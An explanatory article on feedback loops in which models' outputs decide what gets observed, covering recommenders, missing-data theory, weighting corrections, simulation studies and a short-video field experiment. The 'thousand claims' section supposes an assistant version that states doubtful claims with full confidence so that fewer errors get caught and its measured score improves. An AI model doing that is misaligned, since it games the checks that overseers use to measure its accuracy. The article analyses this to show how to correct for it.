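# Feedback loops in which a model's outputs determine what gets observed

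## How a model's outputs decide what gets observed

In machine learning, a feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs affect the data later used to train or evaluate that model. In one common kind, the outputs affect which facts people can observe. A recommender, a system that predicts what each user will like and shows items accordingly, collects opinions almost only about the items it showed. A bank that uses a model to help decide who gets a loan can observe repayment only among the people it lent to. Engineers who retrain the model on those records, or use them to measure its accuracy, are working with a sample that the model's outputs helped determine.

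*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, lists these feedback loops among the hidden problems of running machine learning systems. It is hard to predict before release how a model will behave once it influences its own training data, and the effect is harder to notice when the model changes gradually and is rarely updated.

### A table with most of its entries missing

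An entry is a unit whose true value someone could in principle learn. In a grid with a row for every user and a column for every film, each cell is an entry, and its true value is the rating that user would give that film. This value exists whether or not anybody records it, and in a real service almost all cells are blank.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses a toy grid of film ratings. Horror lovers give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, romance lovers do the reverse, and both groups give dramas three. If the catalogue holds equal numbers of each genre, every user's true average is three stars. But people mostly watch and rate what they like. A horror lover who rates only horror films and dramas, in equal numbers, has a logged average of four stars, and the missing ratings can't be inferred from the log.

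An AI assistant's claims fit the same picture, with a single column. Each claim is an entry whose value is true or false, and the entry becomes observed when a person or a trusted procedure checks whether the claim is correct.

Most entries in a recommender's log depend on exposure, the event that the system shows an item to a user, because users cannot respond to items they are not shown. Exposure bias is the error of treating items that a system rarely showed as items that people do not want. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a confusion between "not exposed" and "not of interest". A user who sees ten recommended films gives no feedback on the thousands that were never recommended. The log therefore only shows how likely users are to click on items the system chose to show, which may differ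 from how likely they would be to click if it showed everything.

### The loop

The cycle has four steps.

1. The model produces outputs: a ranked list of films, a risk score, an answer to a question.
2. The outputs affect which entries people observe.
3. Engineers train the model on the observed entries, or judge it by them.
4. The retrained model, or whichever model scored best, produces the next outputs.

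Retraining creates a feedback loop of this kind only if the model's decisions determine which new records enter the data set. For example, an employer learns about the skills of only the candidates it hired. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that if new records are added regardless of the model's decisions, the model is simply accumulating data.

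A feedback loop can form even without retraining, because testing models on selected entries influences which model is chosen next. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, note that a test on logged behaviour favours candidates that resemble the recommender that was running when the log was made. A new system that would have shown people different films gets little credit for them, because the log contains few reactions to those films. Testing on fixed logs is still widespread. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without considering model updates.

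Algorithmic confounding, a term from the title of Chaney and colleagues' paper, is the mixing of people's own preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations in recorded behaviour. Preferences are a confounder, or common cause, because they shape today's clicks and also shaped the past clicks from which the system built today's list. An analyst therefore cannot easily tell how much of a click is due to taste and how much to the list. Unlike exposure bias, which concerns how people read the blank cells of the grid, algorithmic confounding affects the filled ones.

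Some writers use the term more broadly, for any pattern in the data that results from a designer's goals. The online book *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Algorithmically confounded*, gives the example of Facebook, where an unusually large number of users had about 20 friends because the company nudged people with few friends to add more until they reached 20. A sociologist who did not know this could have based a theory of friendship on the pattern.

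### Selection, recording and the value itself

A model's output can affect an entry in three ways that people often confuse. Take one user and one horror film. The recommender can leave the film off the list, so the user's opinion stays unknown. It can show a high average score next to the title, which leads a user who privately thinks the film is worth three stars to enter four. The entry is then observed, but the recorded value is wrong. Or a few months of horror recommendations can give the user a taste for horror, so that a four-star rating accurately records an opinion that has changed.

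These need to be distinguished because they have different remedies. Statistical weighting, described below, can correct for selection bias, but it cannot fix a rating that was wrong when the user entered it or estimate what the user would have liked without the recommender.

The closest thing to a standard classification is Pagan and colleagues' set of five loops, which does not match this division exactly. Two of their loops are forms of selection. In one, the decision determines whose outcome becomes known, as in hiring. In the other, it drives people out of the pool, as when speakers with a foreign accent give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them. A third loop changes a person's actual characteristics, and so the underlying value, as when news recommendations shift a reader's political opinion. A fourth changes measured features, and so what is on record, as when a credit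 score rises after a loan is repaid. The fifth is harder to place. A lender who charges a risky customer more interest makes default more likely, and Pagan and colleagues class this as measurement bias because they treat repayment as a proxy for creditworthiness. But the default is real, and for anyone asking what would have happened at the lower rate, the higher rate has changed the value itself.

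The three effects can also differ in direction. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with two groups of users, about 500 in each, in which anyone who did not get a recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 people to 89. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and recommendations fed back only into the measured interest. This loop removed the error because each new reaction supplied better information. So knowing that a loop exists is not enough to predict whether the data will become distorted, or in which direction.

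Behaviour is a poor guide to which effect is at work. Chaney and colleagues note that a recommender may change what people click on without changing their preferences, especially over short periods. An assistant's claims are usually less likely to change the underlying value. The date of a battle, for example, does not depend on how the assistant words it. Predictions are an exception, since a claim that a shop will run out of flour can come true because people read it.

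### Why an entry is missing

How much harm selection does depends on why entries are missing. The standard vocabulary for this goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, explain the resulting categories with a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils' weight is missing.

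If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the data are missing completely at random, which means the chance of a blank doesn't depend on any of the variables. The remaining pupils are a smaller but representative sample.

If teenagers of certain ages refuse to give their weight out of rebelliousness, and the school knows everyone's age, the data are missing at random. The name is unfortunate, since the blanks are not spread randomly across the school. The term means that among pupils of the same recorded age, whether a pupil answered is unrelated to their weight. The analyst can therefore calculate the obesity rate at each age from those who answered, then combine the rates according to each age's share of the school.

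If obese pupils leave a question about their weight blank because they are embarrassed, the data are missing not at random, meaning that whether an entry is observed depends on its unknown value, even after allowing for everything recorded. Comparing pupils of the same age then no longer corrects for the missing answers.

Whether missing data count as missing at random depends partly on what was recorded. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of a statistics textbook, gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The missing weights can count as missing at random if the surface was recorded. If it wasn't, and heavier objects tended to be placed on the soft surface, the weights are missing not at random, even though the scale behaved the same way.

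Ratings look like a case of the hard kind, because whether people rate a song seems to depend on what they think of it. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey of users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast internet radio, where listeners could rate the song that was playing. About 65% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs that leave them neutral. The researchers also had each user rate ten songs drawn at random, and high ratings were many times rarer there than among the ratings the same people had chosen to give. Marlin and colleagues concede that this gap alone doesn't prove that opinions affect which songs get rated, since a richer model of taste might account for it, but the gap and the survey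 answers together are hard to explain any other way.

### A thousand claims

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an invented case. An assistant makes 1,000 claims. It words 800 of them confidently, and 40 of those are false. It hedges the other 200, and 60 of those are false. The true error rate is therefore 100 in 1,000, or 10%. People check a tenth of the confident claims and half of the hedged ones, choosing within each group as if by lottery. (What people actually choose to check is an empirical matter for later.) On average they get this:

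| Wording | Claims | False | Share checked | Checks | False claims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 40 | 10% | 80 | 4 |
| Hedged | 200 | 60 | 50% | 100 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 18% | 180 | 34 |

Dividing errors found by checks made gives 34 out of 180, or 18.9%, nearly double the true error rate. Every check was accurate. The estimate is too high only because hedged claims were overrepresented among those that people checked.

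The repair uses the observation probability, also called the propensity: the chance that a given entry is observed, given what was known when the selection was made. Here it is 0.1 for a confident claim and 0.5 for a hedged one. Inverse probability weighting counts each observed entry one divided by its observation probability times. A false confident claim that someone caught stands for ten, and a false hedged one stands for two:

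4/0.1 + 30/0.5 = 40 + 60 = 100 false claims, or 10%.

This works on average for any mixture of claims. A false claim with observation probability *p* adds 1/*p* to the sum when it is observed, so its expected contribution is *p* × 1/*p* = 1. Schnabel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a matrix of ratings.

The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. These are known exactly when a recommender picks items at random with probabilities it sets, but when users choose what to watch and rate, an analyst has to estimate them and can leave out relevant factors. For example, if the log did not record how the assistant worded each claim, the analyst would have to pool all the claims. In the pooled data, people would have checked 34% of the false claims and 16% of the true ones, so the data would be missing not at random.

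The same problem arises if people are more likely to check false claims because those claims look suspicious. Suppose they still check 80 confident claims, but 12 of those are false. Dividing by 0.1 turns the 12 into 120, which brings the estimated total of false claims to 180 and the estimated error rate to 18%. Calculating the correct weights would require knowing which claims are false.

The loop closes when a developer scores the assistant by the number of false claims that people catch. If a new version states the 200 doubtful claims with full confidence but is otherwise unchanged, and people still check a tenth of confident-sounding claims, they catch 10 errors instead of 34. The developer's score improves greatly, but the assistant still makes 100 false claims. The weighted count, 10/0.1, is still 100.

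Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. With the original checking rates, and each claim drawn independently, the estimate of 10% is typically off by about two percentage points in either direction. If only 1% of confident claims are checked, the typical error grows to more than six points. In about two rounds out of three, the checkers would then find no false confident claims, and the estimate would be around 6%. In the remaining rounds, each false confident claim they found would count as a hundred.

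The method needs positivity, the condition that every entry has an observation probability above zero, and breaks down without it. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) explains why in a medical setting: without positivity, there are no observed counterparts from which to fill in the missing values, even when the data are missing at random. If nobody ever checks a confident claim, the checks on hedged claims still give an estimate of 60 false ones among the 200, but anywhere from 0 to 800 of the confident claims could be false. The total could therefore be anywhere from 60 to 860, an error rate of 6% to 86%, and checking more hedged claims will not narrow that range.

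Even this range assumes that people pick hedged claims at random. Without that assumption, we have only 30 known errors and 900 unexamined claims, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) restate the general rule that, with no assumptions about the missing values, the width of the range equals the unobserved share multiplied by the distance between the lowest and highest possible values. They credit the rule to earlier work by the economist Charles Manski. If half of a set of one-to-five-star ratings are missing, the range for the average is two stars wide.

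Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report such ranges. Many prefer a single number, which they can get only by assuming something about the cases nobody saw. Chen and colleagues instead used an assumption to narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. They had language models read customer-service conversations and score how satisfied each customer seemed, including customers who left no rating. They assume that once a customer's true rating is fixed, the model's score carries no further information about whether the customer responded. In experiments that combined real dialogues with simulated elements, this made the ranges about 89% narrower, even though the scores did not have to be accurate. But the calculation divides by the chance of a response at each rating level, so that chance has to be above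 zero.

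## A simulated recommender retrained on behaviour it influenced

A real log doesn't record how much people would have liked the items they never tried, so it is hard to tell how far a recommender has pulled them away from what they would have liked best. In a simulation, the designers can measure this because they set every user's preference for every item. Chaney and colleagues built one to find out what happens when engineers keep retraining a recommender on behaviour it has influenced.

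### How the simulated users choose

The simulated community has 100 users. Each user has a fixed utility for each item, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the user would get out of it. The program calculates this number from how well the user's 20 preferences match the item's 20 attributes. Some preferences are much more common than others, so the community has a mainstream and minorities.

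Utility has two parts:

*V* = *P* + *Q*

*P* is the part the user knows before choosing, for example from a trailer, and *Q* is the part the user discovers only afterwards. The recommender knows neither. At each step, every user picks exactly one item, the one with the highest value of

*P* × *n*^(−0.8)

where *n* is the item's position in the recommended list. The second factor represents people's tendency to click on things near the top. It equals 1 for the first position, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so an item in tenth place needs more than six times the known utility of the top item to be the user's choice. On average, users know 98% of their true utility in advance. The recommender therefore has little to teach them about any given item, and influences them almost entirely through the order of the list.

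Users never pick the same item twice. At each step, the program mixes ten new items into the lists at random to represent things people find without the recommender's help.

Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. The popularity recommender gives everyone the same list, ordered by how many users have chosen each item. Content filtering matches the attributes of items to preferences estimated from the user's past choices. Matrix factorisation infers hidden dimensions of taste from which users chose which items. Social filtering favours items chosen by the user's connections. The other two are baselines. One recommends items at random, and the other is an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true utility to each user, which is information no real system could have.

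### Training once and training at every step

Each recommender ran on two schedules.

| Schedule | Start-up steps | Steps with recommendations | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 50 | 50 | Once, after the start-up |
| Repeated | 10 | 90 | At every step after the start-up, on all data so far |

During the start-up, users see the newest items in random order, so the recommender doesn't influence their choices. On the single schedule, the model is trained only on those choices. On the repeated schedule, about 90% of the training data by the end of the run comes from choices users made from lists the model had ordered. Chaney and colleagues ran every simulation with ten random seeds, each producing a different invented community, and averaged the results.

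Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people have each watched ten films and five are the same, they have watched 15 different films between them, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is harmless, since people with similar tastes would pick many of the same films even with perfect recommendations. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that the same two users had under the ideal recommender and counted only the excess as homogenisation.

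After a single training, overlap between users rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to about that level. With repeated training, the excess kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without a matching rise in utility. These figures compare each user with the user the recommender estimated to be most similar. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, every recommender except the random one again produced more overlap than the ideal. Of these, popularity produced the most and content filtering the least.

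Under all the algorithms, users who got less utility than they would have under the ideal recommender tended to have more excess overlap with their closest match. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenisation pushes some people into worse choices. But the lower utility and the excess overlap could also both result from a model representing someone's unusual taste badly, since it would then rank items badly for that person and might also fill the top of the list with items that suit everybody else.

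They measured how unevenly choices were spread over the catalogue with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in popularity between two items drawn at random, divided by twice the average popularity. If four films have ten viewers each, the coefficient is 0. If one film has all 40 viewers, it is 0.75, and it approaches 1 when a single film dominates a large catalogue. Repeated retraining strengthened the recommenders' effects on this measure too, but these effects did not correspond to the effects on homogenisation. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, yet matrix factorisation concentrated choices on fewer items. Users can become more alike without a few items becoming dominant. For example, if each user chose the same items as their closest match and had none in common with anyone else, no item would dominate.

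Some of the difference between the schedules' results may come from other differences in the setup, not from retraining. The model that was trained once had five times as many start-up steps to learn from, and only 50 steps in which to influence users. It could also recommend only items from the first half of the run, which its users were gradually using up.

### Which assumptions carry the result

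Because the simulation holds users' preferences fixed, any change in what they choose must come from which items are available and how the list orders them. This usefully separates selection from changes in taste, but it rules out people coming to like what they are shown. If they did, the loss of utility would be smaller.

The rule of one choice per step also matters, because a simulated user who gets a bad list must still pick something, while a real user can close the app. The model then treats that forced pick as a sign of taste. Chaney and colleagues argue that letting users' activity vary would not change the results much. They did test other formulas for the effect of list position, and the results held.

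The recommenders also don't correct for their own influence on the data. In a preliminary test with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation. A later section explains such corrections.

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender and schedule. Their results were qualitatively similar, with mild homogenisation after one training and much more with repeated training. They had to guess at many details. For example, they could not tell whether a new item mixed into a list once could appear again later. The original paper also gives the run length as 1,000 intervals in one place, but its step counts add up to 100, the length Lucherini and colleagues used.

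The same research group found that changing one line of code could reverse part of the result. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) say they first paired each user with the person whose true preferences were most similar, instead of using the recommender's estimates to choose the pair. With that pairing, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users less than the ideal recommender did.

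Both ways of pairing are reasonable, but they measure different things. Two people whom the model represents as nearly identical get nearly identical lists even if their real tastes differ, so their overlap easily exceeds the ideal. If their real tastes are nearly identical, the ideal recommender would also give them nearly identical lists, and an imperfect system will often produce less overlap than that. The finding is therefore that retraining makes people too similar to those the model confuses them with, which doesn't imply that people with the same taste become too similar to one another. This objection doesn't apply to the result for random pairs, because that result doesn't depend on how the closest match is chosen.

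### Narrower people or more similar people

People can become more alike without any of them consuming a narrower range of things. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, distinguished these two effects in a simulation with 1,000 users and 100 rounds. Each item had a quality that everyone valued and a genre, represented as a point on a line. Users enjoyed an item less the further its genre was from their favourite point.

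Compared with no recommendations, three recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduced the differences between users' average genres. Most users had tastes near the middle of the line, so items there got the most views, and the recommenders drew people with unusual tastes towards them. The range of genres each user consumed widened for users with unusual tastes and narrowed for mainstream users, so the average range barely changed.

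Chaney and colleagues' overlap measure compares users with one another. The results of the newer simulations seem to conflict on a separate question, whether each person's own consumption becomes narrower.

### Starting from real purchases and songs

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories. They used six months of real data to set up the simulation, then simulated 24 months of purchases and retrained the recommender after each month. They took the dates and the number of purchases from the real records and simulated only what people bought.

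The main setting is the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items for a given purchase. Otherwise the user chooses independently from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are random items the user has never bought. Barlacchi and colleagues tested six adoption rates with seven recommenders, three runs each.

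They calculated a Gini coefficient for each customer, showing how unevenly that person's purchases were spread over the things they had bought, and another for the whole market. At the end of the 24 months, individual purchases were more varied at higher adoption rates, with the average individual coefficient 11% to 35% lower depending on the recommender. Collective demand was generally more concentrated at those rates, with the market's coefficient up to 28% higher.

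In the most extreme case, LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between customers and products, recommended only the 20 most popular items. If customers who had each kept buying one personal favourite all switched to that list, each person's purchases would become more even, but the community's purchases would concentrate on those 20 items. LightGCN also raised the average Jaccard index between customers by as much as 110%. Under NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate of the seven models, the index fell by up to 33%, and the market ended up about as concentrated as it was without recommendations. Adoption made almost no difference to the variety of purchases among the lightest buyers, perhaps because the models had too little data on them.

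A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), ran eight recommenders on two data sets, five times each. One data set covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and the other covered 366 users of the music service Last.fm and 9,254 artists. The study again simulated 24 months and compared adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

At the end of the simulation, individual users' listening on Last.fm was much more even when adoption was higher, but individual purchases on Amazon changed only mildly. Collective demand on Amazon, however, became much more concentrated. Under an algorithm called SpectralCF, its Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. Collective concentration on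 Last.fm changed little. The most popular music there gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from existing ones.

Even on Amazon data, the two papers don't fully agree. The individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35% in the first paper but changed only mildly in the second, where it first rose slightly for some recommenders. SpectralCF's effect on customers' similarity was moderate in the first paper and among the strongest in the second. The team used the same rule for independent choices both times, but they selected customers differently and retrained on different stretches of past data. Details like these evidently affect the numbers a lot.

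### Comparing adoption rates and following one through time

The 2026 paper also analyses the same runs over time. Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed the individual Gini coefficient from month to month, rather than comparing rates in the final month. The coefficient rose steadily on both data sets and at every rate, so each person's consumption became less even over time. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

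A small table with invented Gini coefficients shows how the two comparisons can point in opposite directions.

| | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the recommender | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Everybody follows it | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only the last column shows the effect of following the recommender, because it compares people at the same date with and without its influence. Down that column, the coefficient falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so recommendations seem to make people's consumption more varied. Along the bottom row, it rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so consumption seems to become narrower under the recommender. Both statements are correct, but the row mixes the recommender's influence with everything else that happens over two years.

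"Illusory" is therefore too strong. On Last.fm, the advantage of high adoption was still there after 24 months. Individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused that fall. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people their own past favourites and whatever is already popular. That creates a feedback loop without any recommender.

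Part of the rise may come from the arithmetic of the Gini coefficient. Suppose a customer buys coffee every other time and something new each time in between. After four purchases, the counts are two for coffee and one for each of two other items, which gives a coefficient of 0.17. After 40 purchases, the counts are 20 for coffee and one for each of 20 other items, which gives 0.45. The customer's habits have not changed, but the coefficient rises because it compares running totals and covers only items the customer has already bought.

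For the same reason, these results cannot directly contradict those of Chaney and colleagues. In their simulation, nobody chooses an item twice, so every count is one and the individual coefficient would be 0 for every user at every step.

### Changing only the retraining

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of retraining a recommender for restaurants and other food venues. It compares two simulations that differ only in how the recommender is trained. Both used phone location records to simulate 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit, and 8,000 in Chicago. Residents kept their real schedules, and the recommender suggested up to 20 places within reach that still had room. One simulation retrained the recommender every week for about three years on the previous four months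 of visits. The other trained it once, on real visits.

Depending on the city and the algorithm, 21% to 71% of venues ended up with no visits from simulated residents over three months when the recommender was retrained weekly, compared with 5% to 30% when it was trained only once. Weng and colleagues calculate that retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. Retraining also raised the Gini coefficient of visits by 6% to 15%.

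The cause is a form of selection. A venue that nobody visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the recommender then stops suggesting it. All residents in this simulation always follow the suggestions, so the venue's chance of another visit falls to zero. This violates positivity, which means that reweighting the recorded visits cannot show whether people would have liked the venue. The percentages depend on the strict assumption that all residents comply. If some ignored the suggestions and went where they had gone in reality, fewer venues should end up empty.

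Weng and colleagues also measured income segregation, or how unevenly time was divided among visitors from different income groups. For three algorithms, retraining amplified their existing effect on it. One, which recommends each person's most visited places, raised segregation above its level in the real data when trained once, and retraining raised it further. The other two, which rely more on other people's visits, reduced segregation, and retraining reduced it further.

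In Boston, Weng and colleagues boosted less popular places in the ranking, a simple change that cut the share of unvisited venues by 54% to 75% and reduced accuracy on past visits by less than 15%. A developer who looked only at that accuracy would reject the change, because the benefit appears only once people act on the new lists. Stoecker and colleagues found only 24 studies that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of retraining or with live users.

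### What a simulation cannot establish

Winecoff and colleagues compare this kind of simulation to a laboratory experiment. They cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which resembles no real city but shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to separate groups. Similarly, Chaney and colleagues show that repeated retraining can make people's choices more alike than their tastes warrant, even if nobody's taste changes. The strength of the effect on a real service depends on how people react to recommendation lists, which the simulation takes as given.

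The Amazon simulations start from real purchase records, but the rules for following or ignoring the recommender generate every purchase after the first six months. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that these rules leave out price, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty, and that the results need checking against data from real customers. The purchase records also don't include true utilities, so if more people buy coffee, the simulation can't show whether they are settling for something worse or have found something they like. To learn how people respond when a platform changes what it shows them, researchers have to change what real users see, as in the field experiment on a short-video platform in the next section.

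## A field experiment on a short-video platform

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users, and their late-night use went up. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) attribute the rise to the recommender, which they think learned about users' tastes from their reactions to the reminders.

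### How the platform promoted the reminders

The recommender scores each candidate video for each user, using features of the video, the context (including the time of day) and a profile inferred from the user's past behaviour. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the sleep reminders' scores for users in the treatment group. A reminder could still rank too low to be shown. The platform removed the bonus once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted showing, in a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day.

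Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users who were active on the first day, split evenly between the treatment and control groups. In the treatment group, 18.48% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of control users, who got theirs through the ordinary ranking. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Among them, treatment and control users received reminders at almost the same rate and spent about the same time on the app, as expected if the bonus worked only at night.

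During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than control users did, and 2.18% more time overall. In a separate week-by-week analysis, late-night use stayed higher for at least eight weeks after the campaign, with the difference falling from 13.8% in the campaign week to 6.9% in the week after and 3.6% in the eighth week after. Total use was 0.8% to 1.0% higher over the first six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for this smaller effect is fairly weak, because each weekly estimate is only about twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation.

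The platform chose the groups at random, so these differences are good evidence that the campaign increased use, but randomisation does not show how.

### The effect on people who got a reminder

The percentages above are averages over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder. Assignment to that group changed exposure for only about 16.22% of users, the difference between 18.48% and 2.26%. If it affected people's use only by putting a reminder in their feed, those users must account for the whole effect. The effect on them is then the average effect divided by 0.1622, or about six times as large. Luo and colleagues report both versions for the campaign week:

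| Outcome | Effect across all assigned users | Implied effect on users whose exposure changed |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time watching live streams | None detected | None detected |

A single short video seems unlikely to nearly double someone's late-night use, and the choice of baseline partly explains the 92.85% figure. The increase is relative to average late-night use in a population that includes the third of users who had none, but only people already on the app at night could get a boosted showing. Leaving out the others raises the baseline by about half and reduces the increase to about 60%. The true figure is probably lower still, because heavy night users had more chances to see a reminder, so normal use among those who got a boosted showing was probably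 above even this baseline.

An increase of that size is still surprising. The reminder takes up less than half a minute, so something else must have kept people watching for weeks.

### Missing evidence and the inaction zone

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and collected few reactions that could have corrected the estimate. The bonus led the recommender to show videos that the ordinary ranking would have kept out, and users' reactions supplied the missing evidence. The campaign thus raised the observation probability of entries that would otherwise almost always have stayed blank.

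Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates, because a system that overrates a user's taste for some content keeps showing it and soon records that the user skips it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this asymmetry produces a bias even when the learner never completely stops sampling. Suppose an option's true average payoff is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive, but only once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3, because fewer new results dilute it. With normally distributed payoffs, about 59% of such learners end up underestimating the option. More sampling eventually removes the bias, but a learner may never do it. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) notes that a greedy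 procedure, which always picks the option that looks best so far, can get stuck on a worse one.

To explain why the effect lasted, Luo and colleagues add a threshold. Let *θ* be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and *m* the recommender's current estimate of it. In a simplified version of their model, new evidence changes the estimate by

*ω* × (*θ* − *m*)

where *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of evidence. Because updating has costs, the platform changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold. Smaller movements fall in what they call the inaction zone, and the old recommendations continue.

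For example, suppose the best share is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. If routine behaviour provides evidence with a weight of 0.2, the estimate moves by 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the recommendations stay the same. If a forced showing raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, to 0.4. The platform then recommends more celebrity videos and keeps doing so after the bonus ends.

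The threshold is an assumption, since the researchers did not observe the platform's rule for updating. Without a threshold, routine evidence would also correct the estimate, but more slowly, unless the system never showed the content.

Each user got at most one forced showing, so the model also requires that showing to be very informative. Reactions from other treated users can't easily make up for having only one, because whatever the recommender learns from them about users in general also changes the control group's feeds and mostly cancels out when the groups are compared. The lasting difference therefore has to come mainly from what the system learned about each treated user. One reaction could still have started a larger change if it led the system to show that user a few more celebrity videos, and the user's reactions to those led to more.

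### What changed in the feeds

The mix of videos recommended to treated users changed and stayed changed after the campaign, as expected if the recommender had revised its estimates of their tastes. Over the following eight weeks, games had a 3.89% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of control users', while books, cars and news had smaller shares. Across 38 categories, those that had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign generally gained more.

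Celebrity entertainment itself made up about 2% of recommendations and rose by only 0.58% of that amount after the campaign. At 400 videos a day, that is one extra celebrity video every three weeks for the average treated user, or one every three or four days if the whole gain went to those whose exposure changed. The increase in games was about 13 times as large, so a newly discovered taste for celebrities could explain the results only if it acted mostly through related content.

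The extra late-night use might also have caused the new mix, rather than the reverse. Because scores depend on the time of day, people who use the app more at 2 a.m. get more of whatever the recommender tends to show then. If that includes many games and cartoons, their share of the daily feed rises even if the recommender's estimates of people's tastes don't change. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations, but Luo and colleagues compare whole days.

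Luo and colleagues also looked at conversion rates, the share of recommended videos that people played. The reminders could have worked as advertising for celebrity content, making people more willing to play celebrity videos and similar ones. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, but the rise had no clear relationship with how closely a category was linked to celebrity content. They conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. They accept that they cannot fully exclude a stronger attachment to the platform, but note that people did not watch more live streams. That counts against attachment to the app as a whole, but people could still have developed a greater appetite for short videos in general, which would also raise conversion rates across categories.

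The last test compares users by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. Luo and colleagues divided them into five equal groups and measured how much the campaign changed the celebrity share of their recommendations that week. The share barely changed for the group with the most earlier exposure, rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the next two groups, and rose by 0.62% in each of the two groups with the least. They take the peak in the middle as support for their mechanism, since the campaign should have added the most information about users whose interest had shown up in the data but was still uncertain.

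This is weak support. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant, so the peak may be noise. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the recommender already had accurate or confident estimates for users in the bottom groups, which fits poorly with their premise that a system learns little about tastes it seldom serves. Their mechanism would have explained the largest effect appearing in the bottom groups at least as well.

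### Learning about a taste or creating one

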